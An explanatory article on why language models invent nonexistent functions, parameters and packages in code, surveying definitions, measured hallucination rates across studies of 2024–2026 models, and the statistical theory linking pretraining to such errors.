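# Why language models invent software interfaces that do not exist, and whether the problem can be solved

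## What is a hallucinated API?

A hallucinated API is a function, parameter, module or package that a language model presents as real but that does not exist in the software or version concerned. Developers use language models, the technology behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write a large share of new code. Most of that code refers to real software, but some of it calls invented items, with correct syntax, sensible names and often a confident explanation of how they work. The developer usually finds out when the program fails. If the invented item is a package, and a stranger has since published one under the same name, the developer may install it.

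### APIs, packages and registries

A program that draws a chart or opens a spreadsheet usually calls code that other people wrote. The part of that code that outside programs may use is its application programming interface, or API. *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (Zhuo, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an API as the public interface through which software exposes elements such as classes and methods. A function is a named operation, a method is a function attached to a particular kind of object (a class), and parameters are the named settings that a function accepts. Online services also have APIs, and programs use them by sending requests to web addresses called endpoints. The software's developers choose all these names, and a caller must reproduce them exactly. In pandas, a Python library for working with tables, the method that deletes repeated rows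 is `drop_duplicates`. Calling `remove_duplicates` produces an error, even though that name would have been just as good.

Developers publish such code in packages, units of software that others install by name. Packages are listed in public indexes called registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Zhuo and colleagues report that more than 590,000 external libraries are available to Python programmers. To use a package, a programmer first installs it and then imports it. The command `pip install pandas` fetches the pandas package from PyPI, and the line `import pandas as pd` makes its contents available to a program under the short name `pd`. Larger packages divide their contents into modules, which a program can import separately.

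### How a model writes a line of code

A language model handles text as tokens, fragments that range from a single character to a whole word. The name `read_yaml` might consist of the tokens `read`, `_` and `yaml`, though the exact split differs between models. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software that runs the model picks one, usually from among the likeliest, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

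P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here each x is a token and the bar means "given". After `pd.read_`, the tokens `csv` and `json` are strong candidates, and `yaml` can become one if the request mentions a YAML file. This loop doesn't check whether the finished name exists in pandas, unless a developer has connected the model to tools that do.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model processes a huge body of text, including code, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes two parts of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of instructions and good answers, and reinforcement learning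 from human feedback shifts it towards answers that people prefer. Developers of coding models also reward them for code that passes tests. According to the review, supervised fine-tuning doesn't explicitly indicate which tokens the model must not produce, whereas human feedback can make a bad answer less likely.

### A function that pandas lacks

In the pandas library, `read_csv` loads a file of comma-separated values into a table, and `read_json` does the same for JSON, a text format for exchanging data. The library's reference page, *Input/output*, lists twenty functions whose names begin with `read_`, including `read_excel`, `read_xml` and `read_parquet`. Pandas has no `read_yaml`, although YAML, a text format common in configuration files, holds much the same kinds of data as JSON. The latest release did not add one, going by the enhancements in pandas' *What's new in 3.1.0* (2026).

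Suppose a user asks a model to load a staff list from a YAML file. The model might write:

```python
import pandas as pd

df = pd.read_yaml("staff.yaml")
```

When this runs, Python stops with an error:

```
AttributeError: module 'pandas' has no attribute 'read_yaml'
```

In Python, an attribute is anything a program reaches by writing a dot and a name. If the attribute doesn't exist, the error message in recent versions of Python may suggest a similar name that does.

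The guess `read_yaml` is a reasonable one, and a human programmer might well make it. The name is even real elsewhere: R, a language for statistics, has a function called `read_yaml` in its yaml package, as the page *read_yaml function* (2025) shows. Python's own standard library has no YAML reader. A forum user, invisibleroads, in *Add yaml to the standard library*, asked for one and named PyYAML as the more popular of two existing packages. With PyYAML, and a file that holds a list of records, the following works:

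```python
import pandas as pd
import yaml

with open("staff.yaml") as file:
    df = pd.DataFrame(yaml.safe_load(file))
```

### Hallucination and ordinary error

Most broken code from a language model contains the same kinds of errors that programmers make. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) distinguishes these errors from hallucinations by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without replacing what it refers to. Its example of an error is a quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, with a wrong boundary in the step that splits the list. The algorithm is real, and correcting the boundary fixes the program. By contrast, `pd.read_yaml("staff.yaml")` calls a function that does not exist. Changing the file name, the settings or the surrounding lines would not help, so the debugger would have to replace `read_yaml` with something else.

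Calling `pd.read_csv("staff.csv", sep=";")` on a file that separates its columns with commas is an ordinary error rather than a hallucinated API, because every name in the call refers to something real and changing one character fixes it. The call runs and silently produces a useless table, which may well waste more of the developer's time than an immediate crash.

*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) gives a second definition that draws nearly the same line as the first. It defines a hallucination as code that would work if the imagined functions or arguments existed. The `read_yaml` line counts because it would work if that function were added to pandas, while the wrong separator doesn't because the code itself has to change. The paper excludes syntax errors because they resemble mistakes of grammar rather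 than mistakes about the world.

Other researchers define hallucination much more broadly. Gao and colleagues count output that is syntactically correct but is semantically wrong, cannot run, or does not match the request, which includes many ordinary bugs. Zhuo and colleagues note that several studies from the same period treat any bug a model makes as a hallucination. Two published "hallucination rates" may therefore measure quite different things.

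Dasu and colleagues also count false claims about mathematics and computer science as hallucinations, such as the claim that a compression program can shrink every possible file. No future software can make that true. They call an invented function or package a *relative* hallucination, meaning that it doesn't exist now but could later. For example, the pandas developers could add `read_yaml` next month.

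### The kinds of hallucinated API

An invention can occur at any level of an API, and the level largely decides when it comes to light.

| What the model invents | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Package | `pip install` and a name nobody has published | pip finds no matching package |
| Module | `import pandas.io.yaml` | `ModuleNotFoundError` |
| Function | `pd.read_yaml("staff.yaml")` | `AttributeError` |
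| Parameter | `pd.read_json("staff.json", sep=";")` | `TypeError` |
| Behaviour of a real function | `pd.read_csv("staff.yaml")`, with a comment that `read_csv` recognises YAML | No error on a simple file, and a meaningless table |

Package hallucination, the top row, is the kind with security consequences, because anyone can register an unclaimed name. When Dasu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2, a large model available for download, to use an npm package that did not exist, it responded with an install command, a usage example, configuration options and a security tip. In that experiment the request supplied the false name, called a planted name, but models also invent names unprompted. Given a solvable Java task with nothing false in it, MiniMax-M3 produced calls to `CompletableFuture.delayedRun` and `BlockingQueue.shutdownNow`. Both classes are in Java's standard library, but neither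 has the method that MiniMax-M3 called. `shutdownNow` is a real method of a different class.

The parameter in the table has a similar origin. `sep` is a real parameter of `read_csv`, where it specifies the character between columns, but `read_json` does not accept it.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues use Python's error types to sort hallucinations, much as the table does, and one of their measures counts the failures of four types. This is convenient but rough, because a program can raise a `TypeError` without using anything invented, for example by trying to add a number to a piece of text.

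When a model invents an interface's behaviour, the code raises no error. Dasu and colleagues call this a factual hallucination. The code can compile and run even though a comment, a name or the accompanying explanation contains a false claim. In one of their cases, the model gpt-oss 120B supported its code with a made-up quotation from an Intel processor manual.

### Borderline cases

Some missing functions used to exist. For years, pandas included `DataFrame.append`, which added rows to a table. The pandas documentation marks it as deprecated, meaning due for removal, from version 1.4.0, and Built In's *How to Fix AttributeError* explains that version 2.0 removed it. A call to it now raises the same type of error as a call to a function that never existed. In *has the pandas append methods syntax changed*, the programmer NeedsToKnow (2023) reported that Python's error message suggested `_append`,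 a private method that worked.

Such changes are frequent. According to pandas' *What's new in 3.0.0* (2026), the January release added `read_iceberg` and removed both `read_gbq`, which loaded data from Google's BigQuery service, and the `delim_whitespace` parameter of `read_csv`. `read_json` remains but no longer accepts the raw text of a JSON document, so descriptions of it that were accurate for earlier versions are now wrong. In October, version 3.1.0 introduced `DataFrame.select`, so calls to it that failed under 3.0 began to work.

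Whether a name is hallucinated depends on the version in use. A removed function counts as a hallucinated API for the versions that lack it, but the model is reproducing a name that once existed rather than inventing one. Plenty of text still contains such names. For example, Google Cloud's *Migrationsanleitung*, a guide to moving between two BigQuery libraries, has sample code with `pandas.read_gbq`. Zhuo and colleagues left deprecated functions out of their categories because a snippet of code seldom shows which version it targets.

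*PDEP-9* (Garcia, 2023) proposed letting outside projects register their own readers with pandas, so that a function such as `read_duckdb` would be available wherever the right add-on was installed. The pandas project rejected the plan. Under it, `read_yaml` could have existed on one computer but not on another running the same version of pandas.

A model can also choose a function that exists but does the wrong job, which Zhuo and colleagues call intent misuse. In their example, the code needs the length of a vector, but the model supplies `np.abs`, from the numerical library NumPy, which returns the absolute value of each component. For the vector (3, −4), it gives (3, 4), but the length is 5. Dasu and colleagues classify such a case as an error if the function could meet the requirement under some interpretation, and as a hallucination if the model's output falsely describes what the function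 does. Their rule doesn't cover a function that fits no interpretation when the output doesn't describe what it does. This seems better classified as an ordinary error, since nothing in the code is made up. If the model added a comment saying that `np.abs` returns the length of a vector, the same line would be a hallucination.

The name that installs a package can differ from the name that imports it. Google's BigQuery connector installs as `pandas-gbq` and imports as `pandas_gbq`. PyYAML imports as `yaml`, so `import pyyaml` fails even when the package is installed. Although no module named `pyyaml` exists, the package does, and correcting the name fixes the import, so the mistake is closer to a misspelling than to a fabrication. The mismatch can also make a real package look invented to anyone who searches a registry for the names that follow `import` in a program.

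### Existence as something a machine can check

A single line of code can often show whether a software interface exists. For example, `hasattr(pd, "read_yaml")` checks the installed pandas library itself for an attribute of that name and returns `False`. Checking an invented court case or biographical detail requires a search, and finding nothing proves little. The underlying difference, as Gao and colleagues point out, is that people interpret natural language, while machines must parse and execute code without ambiguity.

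The qualification "often" matters, though. Python looks up an attribute only when the line runs, so an invented function in a rarely used part of a program can go unnoticed for months. A registry lookup shows only that somebody has taken a name. Dasu and colleagues saw one model recommend a package for reading oscilloscope files, but the name belonged to an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015. Only people with access to private code can look up the names in it. And in the case of `read_csv` and the YAML file, all the names exist, so the fault appears only when someone compares the resulting table with what was described in the comment.

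## How often do models invent packages and functions?

Invented packages are easier to count than invented functions, because anyone can look up a package name in a public registry, whereas checking a function requires the right version of the right library. The largest studies therefore cover packages, and the most quoted figure comes from models that are now old.

### The study behind "one in five"

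For *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript from 16 models. Half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. For the other half, a language model turned descriptions of popular packages into coding tasks.

Because import names and package names can differ, the researchers took package names from three places rather than from the code alone. They collected install commands, which appeared in 7% of the output. They showed each model its own code and asked which packages it required, and separately asked which packages the original task would require. They counted any name missing from a January 2024 list of the registry's packages as invented.

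The models produced 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, averaged 5.2%. The 13 open models, which anyone can download and run, averaged 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. The lowest rate among the open models was 13.63%, from a very small DeepSeek model.

Models often repeated the names they had invented. The researchers took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name appeared in all ten runs, and in 39% it never appeared again. Most of the invented names (81%) came from only one model. Few of the names looked like typing errors. Among the invented Python names, 13.4% were one or two single-character edits away from a real name, and 48.6% were at least six edits away.

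Temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, also affected the rate. GPT-3.5's rate reached 31.8% at the highest temperature, but the GPT models' rates rose only slightly between 0 and 1, the range most products use. In Python, all 16 models did worse on questions and packages that had become popular in the previous year.

The claim that AI invents one package in five comes from the overall rate of 19.7%. IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025) correctly limited the figure to open models. Without that limit, the claim was already wrong for the leading models of 2024, which invented about one name in twenty. The average is high because 13 of the 16 models were open, and the researchers ran those in a compressed form suited to ordinary hardware. Most of the names also came from direct questions about packages rather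 than from code. The paper appeared at a conference in 2025, but Spracklen and colleagues chose their models in January 2024 and did not change their results after the first version that June.

Rates from the same period vary widely with the method. Spracklen and colleagues measured 4.05% for GPT-4, but an earlier test they cite found 22.2%. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of prompts that led to an invented package, which ranged from 0.22% to 46.15% across 11 models from 2024. GPT-4o averaged 5.42%. Some of the prompts asked for five libraries at once, which gave a model five chances to invent one.

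### The same prompts on models of 2026

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five newer models, released between October 2025 and March 2026, on the prompts from the 2024 study. Each model answered each prompt once in late April 2026, for 199,840 answers in total. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the numbers in the first three.

For this version Churilov checked 2,464 suspect names against the live registries, using two lookup methods for each registry. A name counted as absent only if both methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name registered between April and November still counted as invented, because the package did not exist when the model wrote the name.

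| Model | Invented, % of package mentions | With an invention, % of answers | Python, % of mentions | JavaScript, % of mentions | Refusals, % of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 2.34 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 2.75 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 18.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 3.39 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 8.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 2.66 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 1.97 |
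| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 2.15 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 31.51 |

The rate of invented packages depends on whether it is counted per mention or per answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned packages roughly 30,000 times, and 1,098 of those mentions, or 3.63%, were inventions. They appeared in about 935 of its 39,969 answers, or 2.34%. A developer can use the rate per mention to estimate the chance that a package name the model has just suggested is invented. The rate per answer measures how often a request produces an invented package, and it is lower because many answers mention no package.

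Refusals lower the rate per answer but don't affect the rate per mention, because they count as answers but contain no package names. Churilov counts an answer as a refusal if the model declined or returned no usable code. GPT-5.4-mini, which he ran at minimal reasoning effort to save money, did this on almost a third of the prompts. That is the main reason it has both the highest rate per mention and the lowest rate per answer. Without the refusals, its rate per answer rises from 2.15% to about 3.1%, above Claude Haiku 4.5's 2.4%.

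All five rates per mention lie between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the 5.2% average for the commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, has a rate within the range of the commercial models, so the wide 2024 gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least for this model. The comparison with 2024 is rough, though, because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements and did not ask the models to list packages.

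#### Names that all five models invented

The models shared 104 invented names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These names make up under 5% of the 2,282 distinct inventions but 42% of all invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363). This concentration matters to anyone who might register the names. More than half of the shared names (54) are one edit away from the name of a registered package. Churilov suggests that several models may have learned the same mistake from tutorials and documentation that refer to a package by an informal name, but he did not test this.

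#### What the fourth version corrected

The earlier versions reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and a list of 127 shared names. Churilov had compared the models' output with package lists from 2025 and had treated import names as package names, which can make real packages look invented. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the new checks removed 296 of 1,394 supposed inventions. Of these, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 were names of packages that already existed, and 44 were names no registry would accept. Every model's rate fell by about a fifth. Of the 127 shared names, 26 had come from correct import statements.

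Some errors of this kind probably remain, because Churilov's table for matching import names to packages covers about 1,157 common names. A rarer import name that differs from its package's name is still counted as an invention, which would make the Python rates somewhat too high.

The newer models' rates may also be too low, because the prompts have been public since January 2025 and could have been in their training data. The rates also vary with the type of prompt. Tasks written by a language model led to invented names in about 5% of mentions, compared with 2% to 3% for Stack Overflow questions. No model in the test could search documentation or run its code, as a coding agent can.

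### Python, JavaScript and other languages

In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found that models invented packages more often in JavaScript (21.3%) than in Python (15.8%). All five models from 2026 did so more often in Python. Churilov proposes that newer models have learned npm's fairly uniform naming better than Python's mixture of styles, in which a package's name often differs from its module's name.

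Changes in the models may not fully explain the reversal. *Importing Phantoms* already found a lower rate in JavaScript than in Python, using models from 2024. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested DeepSeek models of the same sizes as two in the original study, and also found higher rates in Python. Deepseek-1.3b invented 35.6% of its package names in Python and 30.0% in JavaScript, while deepseek-6.7b invented 12.6% and 10.2%. If old models show the new pattern, some of the reversal probably comes from the prompts or from how researchers extract the names.

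The DeepSeek results also conflict on model size. The smallest DeepSeek model had the lowest rate of any open model in the 2024 study, yet *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* reports that larger models had rates 16 to 21 percentage points lower than smaller ones in the same family. The rate also depends on the averaging method. The 35.6% for deepseek-1.3b comes from pooling all its Python package names, while averaging the rate prompt by prompt gives 20.7%.

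The rates are higher for less common languages. The same two DeepSeek models invented 49.1% and 44.8% of their package names in Rust, and 40.8% and 24.4% in Ruby. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) puts the overall rate for Rust packages at about 20%, with no consistent advantage for commercial models. A rate of 4% in Python is therefore a poor guide to the rate for a project in Rust. The rates for small open models also still matter to developers who run them on their own computers.

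### Functions and parameters in real libraries

The best recent data on how often models invent functions comes from *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026). They tested 13 models on three Python libraries: PyTorch, which is for building neural networks, and NumPy and SciPy, which are for scientific computing. They used the official documentation and the installed software to determine which functions and parameters existed in each of 29 versions.

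In one of the tests, a model receives unfinished code from a real project, a description of the function that belongs in the gap, and the version of the library, and must supply the missing call. If the name appears in none of the versions the researchers examined, the model almost certainly invented it. The model may also choose the wrong function from those that exist in the given version. The table gives both errors as percentages of completions, for functions that developers added, removed or changed over the period.

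| Model | PyTorch: invented | PyTorch: real but wrong | NumPy: invented | NumPy: real but wrong | SciPy: invented | SciPy: real but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15.6 | 20.1 | 6.2 | 15.8 | 7.3 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9 | 15.1 | 5.3 | 21.3 | 6.0 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 1.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.3 | 10.6 | 6.0 | 11.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 5.1 | 13.1 | 5.0 | 8.6 |
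| Qwen3.5 397B | 18.3 | 17.4 | 9.3 | 20.2 | 8.4 | 15.7 |

Cipollone and colleagues conclude that models mostly confuse real functions rather than fabricate new ones. The table supports this for NumPy and SciPy, but on PyTorch four of the six models invented names at least slightly more often than they chose a wrong real one. The conclusion holds less well in another test, in which the models saw only a module name and a description, with no surrounding code. There GPT-5 invented names for 38.5% of the changing PyTorch functions and chose a wrong real one for 8.0%. GPT-5.5 invented names for only 6.7%.

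The contrast between ordinary code and recall is similar for parameters. When GPT-5.5 was given a function's name and only had to complete the call, 2.4% to 5.0% of the parameters it wrote had never belonged to that function. When it had to recite the function's full list of parameters from memory, the figure was 6.1% to 16.2%. Some of these parameters may be valid, since certain functions accept parameters that they don't list. Cipollone and colleagues think that models writing ordinary code include only the parameters they are most confident about, which hides gaps in their knowledge.

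These tests allowed no tools and no reasoning before the answer. Three models repeated the PyTorch tests with reasoning and scored higher, but they still did worse on changing functions than on stable ones. All three libraries are very popular, so the results may understate how often models invent interfaces if they do so more with rare libraries.

Low rates per call can add up over a program. If a model invents a fraction p of its calls, and each call is independent of the others, the chance that a program with n calls contains at least one invention is

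1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each call independently has a 1% chance of being invented, a program with 30 calls has about a 26% chance of containing at least one invented call. The chance is probably lower for real programs, because most of their calls go to familiar functions and inventions tend to cluster in the same places.

#### Libraries that change quickly

*Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 harder tasks that use young frameworks for building AI applications, such as LangChain and AutoGen. Without access to documentation, GPT-5 made 168 library-related errors. Only 28 were imports of libraries, modules or classes that do not exist. Another 35 were real items imported from the wrong place, and 49 were outdated usage. The rest were missing or unused imports. There were 20 invented imports from Mistral,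 31 from DeepSeek-V3, 37 from Qwen3 and 48 from Llama 3.

If outdated import paths count as hallucinated APIs, as removed functions do, the total for GPT-5 could be more than twice 28.

In a preliminary study of 100 files written by Mistral and DeepSeek models, reported in the same paper, 84 files had at least one import error, but only 25 contained an invented import. Most of the errors were wrong paths and missing import lines.

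#### Where the figures are older or less direct

For Java, the main figures come from Zhuo and colleagues, who tested StarCoder-7B and the 2024 version of GitHub's Copilot assistant. Among completions that differed from the original programmer's code, 25% to 43% contained invented methods or parameters, depending on the model, the language and the task. When the matching completions are included, for a total of 3,000 per setting, these figures imply that roughly 7% to 24% of all completions contained an invention, with the higher values in Java. The results for these two models don't show how often current models invent methods or parameters.

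Miranda-Pena and colleagues report nonexistent library features in 8.1% to 40% of responses to benchmarks that require libraries. Their definition also covers passing the wrong type of data to a real function, so the range is hard to compare with the others. *XREPOTEST* (2026) classifies API hallucinations in unit tests, which are short programs that check other code. Wrong arguments or types for real functions made up less than 10% of the hallucinations in most languages, but 21% to 33% in Julia. These are shares of the hallucinations, so they don't show how often a model hallucinates.

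### Models released since

The newest model with figures above is GPT-5.5, from April 2026. Stronger models have come out since, but their rates have to be inferred from earlier trends, which differ for functions and packages. On the changing parts of PyTorch, the share of completions with invented function names fell quickly within the GPT series, from 15.9% with GPT-5.1 to 4.1% with GPT-5.4 and 3.7% with GPT-5.5. Later models have probably kept that gain. For packages, the best rate was 3.59% in 2024 and 3.63% in 2026, so there is no downward trend to extrapolate. But Churilov did not test every company's largest models, and a stronger model could be well below his range.

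The rates also describe first drafts. A coding agent that installs packages and runs its own code will get errors from many of the invented names and can correct them before a developer reads the program, so the finished code may contain far fewer than the first draft.

Personal experience is a weak guide to rates this low. If a model invents 4% of its package names, a developer has about a 13% chance of seeing 50 real names in a row, assuming the names are independent. To conclude with 95% confidence that the model's rate is below 1% for a given kind of work, the developer would need to see about 300 real names in a row.

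## Why does learning from text produce names that do not exist?

Pretraining teaches a language model what code usually looks like, and an invented name can fit those patterns as well as a real one. If a library names its functions by a convention, the model learns the convention as well as the names, so it can produce names that the library's developers never added. According to statistical theory, a model that predicts text well must also assign some probability to statements it has not seen, and most of those are false.

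### From a request to `read_yaml`

Suppose a user asks for a program that loads `staff.yaml` into a pandas table. The model starts with `import pandas as pd`. If it writes `import yaml` next, it is on the way to the working program that uses PyYAML. The table shows what can happen if it instead goes straight to loading the file. The probabilities are made up for illustration.

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Likeliest alternative |
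|---|---|---|---|
| `import pandas as pd` | `df` | 0.30 | `import`, 0.65 |
| `df = pd.` | `read` | 0.80 | `DataFrame`, 0.12 |
| `df = pd.read` | `_` | 0.99 | none above 0.01 |
| `df = pd.read_` | `yaml` | 0.55 | `csv`, 0.25 |
| `df = pd.read_yaml` | `(` | 0.97 | `_`, 0.01 |

The five probabilities multiply to about 0.13, counting ` = pd.` as certain. A model with these probabilities would call `read_yaml` in about one answer in eight.

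The token `read` is likely because much pandas code begins by reading a file, and the underscore is likely next because all twenty of the library's reader functions have one after `read`. The token after that depends on the file type in the request, since the word after `read_` in the training text usually matches it, as in `read_csv` for `.csv`, `read_json` for `.json` and `read_parquet` for `.parquet`. A model that has learned this pattern will give `yaml` a high probability when the file is `staff.yaml`. The pattern produces the right function name for most file types.

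Nothing in this process looks the name up, so what the model has learned about which functions exist can affect the result only by changing the probabilities.

Once the model has written `pd.read_`, none of the twenty readers can complete the line correctly, and the best continuation would be to give up and start again. Training text seldom shows anyone doing that. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a sentence that ends "actually never mind, I have no idea", which is unlikely to appear in a document. The most likely text after a call to the nonexistent `read_yaml` is an explanation of how it works, because when training text describes a function, that function nearly always exists.

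*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that writing one token at a time doesn't in itself force a model to make errors, because any probability distribution over whole documents can be expressed as next-token probabilities. A perfect predictor would give `pd.read` a low probability whenever the request concerned a YAML file. The remaining question is why training doesn't produce such a predictor.

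### What the training text leaves out

One reason is that documentation describes what exists. The pandas reference has an entry for each function for reading data, but it doesn't list the ones pandas lacks, since there is no limit to what could be listed. Text that mentions a missing function, such as a forum post with an error message or a release note about a removal, is much rarer.

A function's absence from the training text is still some evidence that it does not exist. Pandas is so popular that `read_yaml`, if it existed, would appear there many times. Each time the text after `pd.read_` continues with `csv` or `json`, training also lowers the probability of `yaml` a little. But nearly all of these examples come from programs that read other file types, so they teach the model little about what to write when the file is YAML. For a small library with a few dozen examples online, absence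 is hardly evidence, because many of its real functions won't appear either. A function may also be absent because developers added it after the training data was collected.

The training text also contains false names. Programmers make the same guesses as models and post the failed code, and a name like `read_yaml` appears legitimately in R. Kalai and Nachum's preprint lists such errors in the data among the causes of hallucination, under the phrase "garbage in, garbage out". Cleaning the data would help with these errors, but it would not be enough to stop models from inventing names.

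### The Is-It-Valid problem

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) proves that pretraining creates pressure towards errors even if the training text contains none. It compares generating text with Is-It-Valid, the seemingly easier task of deciding whether a given text is valid.

We can divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. For a software library, V could contain calls to real functions, and E could contain calls to plausible functions that the library doesn't have. Training text comes from a probability distribution p, which gives errors a probability of zero. The trained model is another distribution, p̂.

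An Is-It-Valid test consists half of valid texts, drawn from p, and half of errors, picked from E with equal probability. The language model can serve as the classifier. It labels a text valid if its own probability for that text is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise labels it an error. The theorem is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
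- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid examples that it labels wrongly.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that p̂ gives to all the texts above the threshold and the total that p gives to the same texts.

For example, suppose a library has ten functions, all equally common in code, and there are 1,000 plausible names that it lacks. The training text included only eight of the ten. The model gives each of these eight its correct probability of 0.1 and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the other 1,002 names, about 0.0002 for each. The threshold is 1/1,000, or 0.001, so the classifier accepts the eight functions from the training text and rejects everything else. It wrongly rejects the two missing real functions,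 which make up 10% of the test. The model gives the eight accepted functions a total of 0.8, which is also their share of real code, so δ is zero. The theorem then requires an error rate of at least 2 × 0.1 − 0.01 − 0 = 0.19. The actual rate is just under 0.20, because almost all of the 0.2 goes to names that don't exist.

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Each error above it adds at least 1/|E| to the model's error rate but only half as much to err_iiv, which gives the factor of 2. Valid texts below the threshold are misclassified as errors. A calibrated model gives the texts below the threshold about the right total probability, but the valid ones can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest must go to errors.

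### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The model in the example could avoid all errors by giving all its probability to the eight functions it knows. Their total probability would then be 1 under the model, compared with 0.8 in real code, so δ would be 0.2. The right-hand side of the theorem would fall to −0.01, so the theorem would no longer require any errors.

Pretraining discourages this solution. It minimises a loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x from p. If a program used one of the two real functions to which the model gave zero probability, the loss would be infinite. The model therefore gets a lower loss by giving some probability to names it has not seen, even though it can't tell which of them are real.

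Kalai and colleagues give a more general argument. They multiply the probability of every text above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. At s = 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, the slope of the loss is the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold minus their true total probability. The size of this slope is δ. If δ is not zero, a slight change in s in the right direction will lower the loss. A large neural network can approximate this simple adjustment, so training should find it.

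A model can have a small δ and still know very little. If it gave every plausible text the same probability, its δ would be zero and it would nearly always be wrong. Calibration in the usual sense is stricter, because it requires confidence to match accuracy at every level of confidence. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 30% of them.

There is good evidence that pretrained models come close to this stricter standard on factual questions. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. When pretrained models answered in a word or a sentence, their confidence matched their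 accuracy well. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated, and neither were pretrained models that reasoned step by step before answering. These results support a small δ in code only indirectly, because the questions were not about coding and the measure differs from δ.

The theorem still holds for post-trained models, including coding assistants, but δ may be large for them, in which case the theorem permits a much lower error rate. Kalai and colleagues say that a well-trained assistant should be poorly calibrated in this sense, because it should decline to answer where a pretrained model would guess. They also argue that tests which reward guessing discourage models from declining.

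### Facts that appear only once

The Is-It-Valid theorem is hard to apply directly because nobody knows err_iiv for a real model. Kalai and colleagues therefore work out a special case in which a simple count can replace err_iiv. In this case, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers, and knowing the answer to one question doesn't help with any other. "I don't know" also counts as a valid response. Their main example is birthdays, where one date is correct and the other 364 are wrong, and no rule connects the date to the person's name.

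The count they use is the singleton rate, sr. A question is a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once in the training data, and sr is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c, and min|E_c| is the size of the smallest such set. The third term allows for chance in how the data were sampled. The constants are the same in the 2025 preprint and in *Nature*.

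An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing links the facts a model has seen to its errors on facts it hasn't. Suppose we remove one example at random from the training data. If it was a singleton, meaning a fact that appears only once, the remaining data no longer contain it, so it would be new to a model trained on them. The share of singletons is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next example will be new. On a new question of this type, a model can only guess. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* makes this exact by treating the answers the model never saw as if they were drawn after training, which it can do because the model's output can't depend on them.

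Suppose that the singleton rate is 0.20, that there are 100 million training examples, and that every question has at least 1,000 wrong answers. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.4 and its square root is 10,000, so

err ≥ 0.20 − 0.002 − 0.0146 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ

A perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time. The theorem also shows that a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly on the rest would be wrong no more than about 20% of the time, so the lower bound for calibrated models could not be much higher.

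With 1,000 examples, the third term alone is about 2.4, so the bound is far below zero and rules nothing out. At a singleton rate of 0.20, the bound becomes positive only when there are a little over 300,000 examples.

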